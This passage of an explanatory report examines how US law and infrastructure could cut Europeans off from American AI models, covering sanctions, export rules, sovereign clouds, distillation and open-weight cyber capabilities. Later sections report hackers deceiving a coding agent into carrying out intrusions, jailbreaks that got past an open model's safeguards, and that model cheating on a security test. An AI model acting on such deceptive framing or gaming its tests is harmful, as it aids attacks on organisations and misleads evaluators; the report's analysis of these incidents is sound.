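The US sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, IEEPA lets the government forbid transactions in which a foreign person has an interest. The Treasury's sanctions office runs most IEEPA sanctions programmes. Because the law covers more than exports, the government would not have to show that a model had left the country. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already forbid Americans to provide certain cloud-based services.

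Unlike the export regulations, IEEPA is subject to the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using it to restrict informational materials such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers fall into this category. The Harvard Law Review calls this arguable, and partly for that reason describes IEEPA as a basis that would have been even shakier for the June order. The government could respond that the exemption protects material that already exists, while a model writes each answer on request. Sanctions officials also have no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. A 2019 emergency order on information technology is an unlikely alternative, because the first Trump administration designed it to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States rather than to restrict exports of American ones.

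So IEEPA is poorly suited to withdrawing one model from the whole world, but much better suited to cutting off a named organisation, as the Khan case showed. The organisation need not be in a hostile country, since the International Criminal Court is in The Hague.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which deals with supply at home, lets the president make companies fill defence orders before any others and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the federal emergency agency FEMA used the Act to hold back exports of masks and gloves while it decided whether Americans needed them. Joe Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report on their most powerful models, under an order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

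The Defense Production Act covers services, so using it avoids the argument over whether foreign access to a model counts as an export. But its allocation power is best suited to shortages. Foreign use does not deplete a model's weights, though it does take up capacity on the chips that run the model. For allies, a ban is less likely than an order that gives American government work priority on a company's machines, leaving foreign customers with slower service or none. Those customers might find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary commercial rationing.

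### What has changed since June

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, as entry 4E091, which covered only certain advanced closed models. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from GAO, Congress's audit office, recounts the announcement. The rule stayed in the regulations, although several accounts, including Rozenshtein's, treat it as gone after that. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, a formal control on weights still existed, but his department had chosen not to use it.

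BIS formally removed it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips that they are not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. BIS adds up the chips' "total processing performance", which reflects how many calculations each can do per second and how precise they are, and sets the limit at 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 Nvidia H100 chips, which score 15,832 each, exceed the limit.

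The rule is about China, but it also affects Europeans who own American chips. If a data centre in Europe starts renting more than this amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission, even for chips the centre installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a data centre also needs a licence if its non-Chinese customer trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A European developer with Chinese clients could therefore find it harder to rent chips in Europe. BIS can now also impose these requirements by sending a company an "is-informed" letter.

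This rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that providing computing power is a service outside its remit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, and notes that BIS had itself been asking Congress for a new law. Still, the rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because it puts conditions on the use of chips, which are physical goods shipped abroad, while the June letter involved no shipment.

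The law BIS wanted is the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed its version on 12 January 2026, and four senators, two from each party, had introduced a narrower one in December 2025. The bills share a title but would give BIS very different powers, as the texts of U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) show:

| | House version | Senate version |
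|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| By what route | Any network connection, including the internet | Rented computing infrastructure |
| What the commerce secretary must find | The use could pose a serious risk | The use has demonstrated a serious risk |
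| When the power ends | No end date | After ten years |

The House version would probably have given the June order the legal basis it lacked. IAPS reads it as covering software that people use online, and therefore access to AI models. Under the Senate version, BIS could not have cut off a French company, because that version's list of countries does not include France. The Senate version also covers only listed items, and model weights have not been listed since November. IAPS wants senators to include at least the managed services on which customers train or run models. It does not object to covering online software as well, but says Congress should then be careful about the limits it sets. Neither version had become law by 18 November, and a bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again.

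### Four cases

No licence is needed today for someone in Paris to use a closed American model running in Virginia, because Lutnick withdrew the June letter. BIS could send another tomorrow on the same disputed grounds, and the user would probably lose the service long before anyone settled the dispute. The letter would go to the developer, so the user would have no licence application to make and nothing to appeal. If the House bill became law, the commerce secretary would only have to determine that foreign use of the model could pose a serious risk.

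A Canadian engineer who works directly on the weights at a laboratory in California is more exposed. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review think that giving a foreign person access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. Since weights are no longer on the control list, her employer normally needs no licence. After an is-informed letter it would need one, and she would have to stop work while her American colleagues carried on. A green card would exempt her. She might also be exempt if weights, which only a machine can read, are closer to object code than to technology, though this argument appears in neither source.

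Copying the weights from the United States to a European data centre is an export, whoever owns the building. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that a company can store controlled technology on a foreign server without exporting it, as long as it gives nobody abroad the means to read it. That may cover an encrypted backup, but it is harder to apply to a model in use, because the machine normally has to decrypt the weights to run them and the developer would need to keep local staff away from them. American technology also stays under US export law after it arrives, so BIS could forbid the developer to pass the copy on to a European customer. It is much less clear whether BIS could make a European company stop using a copy it already lawfully held, since these controls mostly restrict transfers. The November rule shows how BIS might try, by calling a change of use a transfer.

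The US government has almost no legal way to cut off an open-weight model that a European hospital has already downloaded. Export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, and even the Diffusion Rule did not cover open models. A letter to the developer would not help, because the developer no longer controls the hospital's copy. The government could try to stop an American developer from publishing its next model, which would raise free-speech objections, or it could restrict the chips the hospital will need when its current ones wear out.

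### China's draft controls

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, whose government is drafting its own export rules. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, software agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. This is nearly the reverse of the American position in June. A user in Paris could keep sending prompts to a model in China, but a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model in a French data centre.

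Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, so the hospital could also keep its copy of a Chinese model. The ministry promises simplified licensing for new open-source exports, but this would still give Beijing a say in whether the next model reaches foreign users. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The list is not final, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

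## Which parts of an AI service can be cut off, and how fast?

A US order works by requiring an American company to stop doing something, so its effect abroad depends on what that company is doing for its customers at the time. A developer that runs its models only on its own machines can cut off service within hours, while a chipmaker that delivered its chips two years ago can withhold little except updates and spare parts.

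### Closed models

When an application calls a closed model through an API, each request includes the model's name and a key that identifies the customer's account. The developer's servers check both before they answer. To withdraw a model, the developer changes the check so that every later request for that model returns an error. The developer doesn't have to visit a data centre or touch the customer's computers, which helps explain how Anthropic could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in under five hours.

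The customer keeps its application and files after this kind of cutoff. How much users lose depends on whether the application's maker has a second model ready. Changing the model name in the request is quick, but instructions tuned for one model often work less well on another, and a bank or hospital may have to test the replacement before relying on it.

Many customers buy the same closed model through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, sometimes in a European data centre. This does not protect them from an order to the developer, as customers who used Fable 5 through these clouds found in June. It also adds a second company that Washington could order to stop the service.

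A cloud contract makes a replacement model easier to find because it covers many models. Hugh Milward, Microsoft's head of corporate affairs in Britain, told MPs in February 2026 that Azure offered around 10,000 AI services, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Only 1,800 of them ran from the UK, so the replacement might well be in another country.

### The cloud underneath

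Losing the cloud platform itself would be much worse, because organisations also keep their records, email and internal software there. In *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech. Here’s How*, Trevor Rudolph (2025), a former White House cybersecurity official, thinks a president could bring this about, at least in the short term. Besides using sanctions and export controls, he suggests, the government could threaten the cloud companies' federal contracts unless they dropped certain European customers. The government could also cut off only some EU countries. He calls the scenario remote, since it would damage the position of American technology in Europe.

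Smaller cutoffs have happened within days. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13%. Within days Microsoft suspended the company's Outlook and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services shortly before the hearing. According to Christakis's *When Governments Pull the Plug* (2025), there is no public evidence that the EU ordered the suspension. EU guidance says that services can count as "economic resources", which nobody may give to a sanctioned company, and he thinks Microsoft probably suspended the accounts as a precaution. In 2019 Adobe announced that it would shut off its design programs in Venezuela because of a US executive order, but within weeks it had a licence to continue.

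Some people expect a cloud cutoff to be far slower. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions unattributed "recent statements" that cloud services would run for at least six months after the US government triggered a kill switch. It also quotes the strategist Ansgar Baums, who suggested that American providers might sell customers such a buffer to leave "space for diplomacy".

For this to work, a European data centre would have to run without software, instructions or staff from the United States, and the provider would have to be legally free to let it. Providers can work on the first condition but have no control over the second. Milward told MPs that one product, Azure Local, can run disconnected "over a period of time for certain types of workload", but gave no figure. An order that takes effect at once, like the one in June, would make it illegal for the provider to use the six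 months its engineers had prepared. The best-documented six-month buffer came from the US government, which in October 2026 gave American companies 180 days to wind down their business with the International Criminal Court.

### The International Criminal Court and its email

In February 2025, Trump signed an executive order under which the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The sanctions covered Khan personally, so the court, which was Microsoft's customer, could continue to use the company's services.

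On 15 May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his email account and access to his bank accounts in Britain (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Court staff told its reporter that Microsoft had cancelled the email address and that Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Its president, Brad Smith, told journalists much the same, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. These statements concerned Microsoft's services to the court and did not say who had disconnected Khan. Even so, the British government declined to comment on the case in July because Microsoft had "strongly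 denied" blocking the account, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

When MPs on the Business and Trade Committee returned to the matter in February 2026, Charlie Maynard told Milward that the US government had "a much bigger stick" over Microsoft than anyone else. Milward replied that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate and respond to that sanction, not Microsoft's." He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides which MPs have working email.

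Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record, after reports that the company had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose the service altogether. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises an article in *The Register*, says Microsoft still maintained that it had never suspended services to the court and that the court decided which of its users had access.

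If the reports of the warning are right, both sides were describing the same event. The court's administrators closed the account because Microsoft had told them that everyone would otherwise lose theirs. A provider can therefore carry out a sanction without switching anything off itself. The published reports give only a range for the date of the disconnection, from February to mid-May, so this cutoff may have taken much longer than the one in June 2026.

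On 9 October 2026, the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court as an institution, having already sanctioned 17 people under the same executive order. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026) reported that this cut the court off from American technology companies. But the State Department's fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *International Criminal Court Sanctions* (2026), lists several general licences, which are standing permissions to do what the sanctions would otherwise forbid. One lets companies help maintain the court's operations for 180 days. Another covers "certain IT-related activities, including cloud and software services", with no stated end date.

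Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, noted that the IT licence covers email, web hosting and video calls. He took this as a sign that Washington wants to avoid strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty movement, and may leave email on even when it sanctions a company in an allied country (Cybernews, *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, 2026). That reading is fair, but the court now keeps its email because the Treasury permits it, and the Treasury can withdraw that permission. The phrase Cybernews quotes from the licence, "services incident to the exchange of communications over the internet", fits email much better than a language model that analyses evidence.

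The court had already replaced Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a German product. Changing software does less to help the individuals under sanctions. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, lost her Dutch and Canadian credit cards after the US sanctioned her in 2025. Her French colleague Nicolas Guillou cannot order online if an American intermediary is involved.

### What sovereign clouds can slow down

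American cloud companies have responded to these worries with sovereign clouds, which are designed to limit foreign control over operations and customer data. They now use the label for their AI services too.

Amazon's version is a separate set of European data centres with its own managers. EU residents operate it, and Amazon plans to move to EU citizens only. Amazon says the service would keep running even if it were disconnected from the rest of the world. The service also has its own source of certificates, the digital documents computers use to check each other's identity. These measures help if someone cuts a cable or if staff in the United States can no longer give support. But Amazon still owns the service, so an order to Amazon would cover it.

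Google sells several versions of its cloud. In the simplest, customers use Google's ordinary infrastructure with software controls on where it processes their data, and an order to Google would affect them about as quickly as it would any other customer. In France, Google also works with S3NS, a partner linked to the defence company Thales. Google also offers an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. If Washington ordered Google to stop supplying a cloud that local staff run, those staff could probably keep it running on the last software version they had received, but without Google's repairs and updates.

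Microsoft offers Microsoft 365 Local, an office suite that customers run on their own premises, and encryption with keys that customers hold. It has also promised that if a government ordered it to suspend its cloud in Europe, it would contest the order in court, and European partners could use a copy of its code stored in Switzerland. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end".

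A lawsuit would keep the service on only if a judge suspended the order while the case went ahead. Critics in the Netherlands see little value in the copy of Microsoft's code held in Switzerland, and NL Times quoted one who said it was of no use to a customer. To revive the service, a partner would need data centres, the customers' data and engineers who understood the code, and this would probably take months. The copy also might not include the weights of models that belong to other developers.

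Chavez points out that a sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract, so a company that kept its promise to keep serving a European hospital could face criminal penalties at home. He thinks the sovereign cloud offers can still slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it. They protect AI services less, because a closed model in a sovereign cloud still belongs to its developer. A letter like Lutnick's in June would oblige the developer to withdraw the model, regardless of how Amazon staffed the data center.

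### Updates, chips and downloaded weights

A customer who runs software on its own machines depends on American companies mainly for updates and support. When updates end, the software still works, but the danger grows as people find security flaws that nobody repairs. A model's weights need no updates, but the operating system and the programs that connect the model to its chips do. Christakis warns that even a country that built its own isolated technology would depend on foreigners for updates and certificates. A certificate expires on a fixed date, so an organisation that cannot renew one may suddenly lose a service months after a cut-off order.

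The US government has sometimes softened this kind of cutoff. When it banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, it let American users keep receiving updates for a time. It also issued licences that let existing networks keep running on equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Chavez points out that no rule required officials to do this in either case.

Installed chips depend even less on their maker. They do their calculations locally, so a US order to Nvidia would not stop a chip already working in France. The rule of November 2026 lets BIS treat some changes of use as new exports, but that provision concerns large amounts of computing for Chinese companies. An order blocking future deliveries would first affect organisations that were still building data centres. An organisation with enough working chips might not be affected for years, until the chips failed or newer models became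 too demanding for them.

An open-weight model that a user has already downloaded stays as good as it was on the day of the download, while models elsewhere improve.

| Layer | Who would carry out the order | How soon users feel it | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its developer's API | Developer | Hours | The application, the customer's files and other models |
| Closed model through a cloud platform | Developer or cloud company | Hours | The rest of the cloud, if the order covers only the model |
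| Cloud platform | Cloud company | Days, or months if the government allows a wind-down | Whatever the customer has copied elsewhere |
| Updates and support | Software and chip companies | Weeks to years, or on the day a certificate expires | The installed system, with growing security risks |
| Chips not yet delivered | Chipmaker or exporter | At the next delivery | Existing machines |
| Chips already installed | Nobody, in most cases | Not until they fail | Everything that runs on them |
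| Open weights already downloaded | Nobody | Never | The model, as it was when downloaded |

### One hospital, four set-ups

Imagine a hospital in Lyon that uses a language model to turn doctors' notes into discharge letters for patients' own doctors.

The hospital's first system is a French application that drafts letters by sending doctors' notes to a closed American model through the developer's API. If the US government orders the developer to stop serving foreigners, the application stops drafting letters that evening. Doctors then write them by hand, or the application's maker switches to another model once the hospital is satisfied that it doesn't misstate doses. Patient records and email are unaffected.

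The hospital then moves to an American cloud, where it uses the same model and also keeps its records and email. An order to the developer has the same effect as before, but an order to the cloud company would cut off the letters, records and email together.

A large Microsoft outage in November 2026 gives some idea of what losing a service is like. Microsoft traced it to a network capacity upgrade. Outlook and Teams failed for millions of users, and NHS England said staff were using IT-failure procedures, including paper records (Hall, *Microsoft ‘deeply sorry’ for disruption caused by major global outage*). Pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions, although a British minister said the outage had mainly affected back-office work. It lasted almost a full day, and many of the EU's central institutions were able to work through it (Miller, *Microsoft faces Washington scrutiny after global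 outage*). The June shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 18 times as long as the Microsoft outage.

Next the hospital replaces the closed model with an open-weight one and keeps it on the American cloud. An order to the model's developer no longer affects the service, but an order to the cloud company still stops everything. The hospital can then install the same model elsewhere if it has its own copy of the weights and can find a host with spare chips. Moving the model might take days. The patient records would be harder to move, and without a recent copy outside the cloud, the hospital might lose access to them.

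Finally, the hospital buys its own servers, runs the open-weight model on them and stores its records there. Neither the developer nor a cloud company can then interrupt the letters. American firms can still refuse to sell the hospital replacement chips or supply updates, which would cause trouble later.

Only sanctions on the hospital itself would still disrupt it quickly, because they reach banks and suppliers as well as technology companies. In August 2026 the State Department designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosted websites and email for activists, as a terrorist organisation. Cybernews reports that the collective immediately lost its PayPal account, internet domain and Italian bank account, and shut down days later. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank, failed in 2022 while still solvent, after the US and Britain sanctioned its Russian parent. Other banks had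 blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer serve it.

A government is unlikely to sanction a hospital in Lyon directly, but the hospital could lose access to an American AI model through an order to the model's developer. The only US order so far to withdraw AI models already in public use went to a developer and covered all foreigners. Once the hospital switches to an open-weight model, such an order no longer affects it, even if it runs the model on an American cloud. Buying its own servers would protect it against a cutoff of the cloud itself, which would be far more harmful but is much less likely.

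### When the company decides

Companies can also cut off or limit a customer without being ordered to, as SpaceX did with Starlink in Ukraine. Chavez says the company controlled the service and set the terms.

Microsoft went further with the defence ministry of Israel, a close American ally. After *The Guardian* reported on the ministry's use of its cloud, the company reviewed its own business records and found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Citing its terms of service, Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including their storage and AI tools, to make sure its services were not being used for mass surveillance of civilians.

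Milward told MPs that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, "we would not have a business for very long." That risk does restrain Microsoft, though probably more with ordinary customers like the hospital than with armies. Chavez adds that customers can protect themselves with contracts that let them leave and take their data with them. Such contracts help more when a supplier decides to cut a customer off than when a government orders it, because in the first case a rival supplier is still free to take the customer on.

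A developer can also withhold a new model before release. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He said that no incident had prompted the pause. Under such a pause, existing customers keep the models they already use, and the company can still give a new model to selected organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

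## Can a cutoff be enforced across borders?

Critics of the June order said that export controls cannot work on a service people reach through a web browser. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued that such controls need a physical chokepoint. When an American company exports a controlled machine, inspectors can check its serial number, where the buyer keeps it and how the buyer uses it, but they have nothing to inspect when a model runs on a server. Other critics said that rivals can copy a model's abilities and that nobody can take back weights once they are public. How much these objections matter depends on whom the government wants to stop, because a hospital and a hacker react differently to losing access.

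### Sorting users by nationality

To open an account with an AI developer, a user typically gives an email address and fills in a form that doesn't ask for nationality. The developer can see which country the connection seems to come from, but the user can easily disguise this with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere. Even a perfect nationality check at signup would not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreign colleague. The R Street Institute concluded that Anthropic could not possibly have complied without cutting off all users.

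To comply with export controls, a provider might have to sort its users by both nationality and location. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives an example in which the same technical information might need no licence if it goes to a Canadian in Canada, need one if it goes to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. The provider would have to know these details before the model replied, and users can lie about them.

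This is a fair account of Anthropic's position on the evening of 12 June, but much of the difficulty came from the wording of the order, which applied according to nationality and took effect immediately. If Washington wanted to cut off France, it could tell developers to close accounts with French billing addresses and refuse connections from French networks. These measures would miss some French users and block some American tourists in France. Developers already exclude whole countries, including China, in roughly this way.

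A government can also block everyone and then restore access for approved users. Lutnick did this on 26 June, when he let listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, cites this as proof that narrower options than a global shutdown existed. The approach suited Mythos 5, which had always gone to selected partners, much better than it would suit Fable 5, which anyone could use. For a mass-market product, the equivalent would be identity checks like those banks make. The R Street Institute correctly objects that banking rules don't legally apply to AI companies, but Congress could write new ones. So cutting off everyone or nobody were the only options that evening, but a government with a few months to prepare would have others.

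### Resold access

Identity checks would not keep everyone out. American developers bar users in China, but a grey market sells those users access. According to Lawfare, intermediaries supply false identities and sometimes recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks in person. Others run "transfer stations", which forward customers' requests to the American developer and hide where they came from. The buyers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, as well as companies that want to copy the models.

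According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*, Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could make that many, so a single account need not look suspicious.

State hackers have also gained access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and confidently attributed to hackers working for the Chinese state. The hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then had it carry out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's ban on Chinese users had not kept the hackers out, but its staff could discover the campaign because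 the model ran on a service the company controlled.

Resellers need somebody to have legitimate access. In June they had no Fable 5 to resell, because Anthropic had switched it off for Americans as well. If the company had managed to exclude only foreigners, the grey market could have continued. But it would have been little use to the hospital in Lyon, which could not lawfully send patients' notes through an anonymous intermediary and would be foolish to rely on an account that might disappear overnight for its discharge letters.

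### Copying a model through its answers

Some grey-market customers want the models' answers as training material. On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI developers. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

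The agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the remark about the Chinese government is an inference. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July. By then Fable 5 had been in service for only three days in June and about two weeks in July. Since training a large model can take months, Moonshot probably used the data late in training, to refine a model it had largely built. If the agencies are right, the 18-day worldwide shutdown under the June order did not keep Fable 5's abilities out of a Chinese model launched a month later.

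Distillation doesn't give the copier the original model's weights, though, and the copier still needs a capable model of its own and enough chips to train it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies advise developers to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld points out that developers may then also give worse answers to honest customers who use the service a lot.

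These defences seem to be having some effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects November reports that Chinese laboratories are struggling with stronger protections against distillation and tighter limits on renting American chips. It estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models, now three to six months, could grow to about nine.

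### Open weights and the test of Kimi K3

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo this easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, also warns that users who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust.

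Switching off a closed model therefore denies an attacker only the capabilities that the best open model lacks. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, measured this gap for Kimi K3. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

One test used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into an attack. The stages range from causing a crash to running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws, while the most capable closed models reached it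 on an average of 20.

In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run had a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

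Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from those models than the testers did. The test network was easier to attack than a real one, with a deliberate path through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Even so, the difference in July was large. An attacker who lost access to the best American models and turned to Kimi K3 would have lost the ability to write the most serious kind of exploit, at least on this benchmark.

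Z.ai narrowed that difference within weeks. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic's researchers then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely in April.

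Anthropic sells closed models and gains when open ones look dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 strong. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security company, tested the model on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also rely on remembered code, so benchmarks built on public code may overstate the abilities of both kinds.

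A test by another company, A Security, avoided the memory problem by using newly built web applications, each with 14 hidden flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open Chinese model, found 93% of them in every run and beat all five closed models in the test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and none came from Anthropic. So attackers who use common kinds of web attack may lose very little if a closed American model is withdrawn.

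Most other measurements put open models some months behind. The estimates below come from AISI, CAISI and the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, covers hacking separately.

| Source | Open models tested | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
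| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Closed models also keep improving. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on one general index in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

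In June, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that he could not see how the administration, after its treatment of Anthropic, could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. He guessed that one might be eight months away. About two months later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Its developer was in Beijing, where the Commerce Department could not enforce a letter.

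### The fight over encryption

American officials had already tried to control software that anyone could copy. Until the mid-1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only weakened versions, usually limited to 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a determined person to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many for any computer to try. Netscape therefore made a strong version of its web browser for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days, mostly on idle workstations.

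Export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The rules did not restrict printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a working program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, though it later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Software companies meanwhile complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In January 2000 the Clinton administration lifted most of the restrictions. Just Security counts cryptography among the technologies to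 which export agencies successfully adapted, but in this case they adapted largely by dropping the controls.

The comparison holds well for open-weight models. Like PGP, they are files that anyone can copy, developers outside the United States publish some of the best ones, and free-speech law makes them hard for a government to suppress at home. The comparison fails for closed models because users of Fable 5 never had a copy to smuggle. Encryption software ran on the customer's own computer, so one smuggled copy could supply a whole country. Zimmermann also wrote the first version of PGP largely on his own, from published mathematics, while training a frontier model takes months on a very large cluster of chips. PGP's encryption also stayed strong for more than a year, but newer models overtake a frontier model within that time.

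The encryption rules did work on some people. For years, ordinary foreigners who downloaded Netscape's browser used the version with weak encryption, though anyone who cared enough to look could find PGP.

### What a cutoff costs at home

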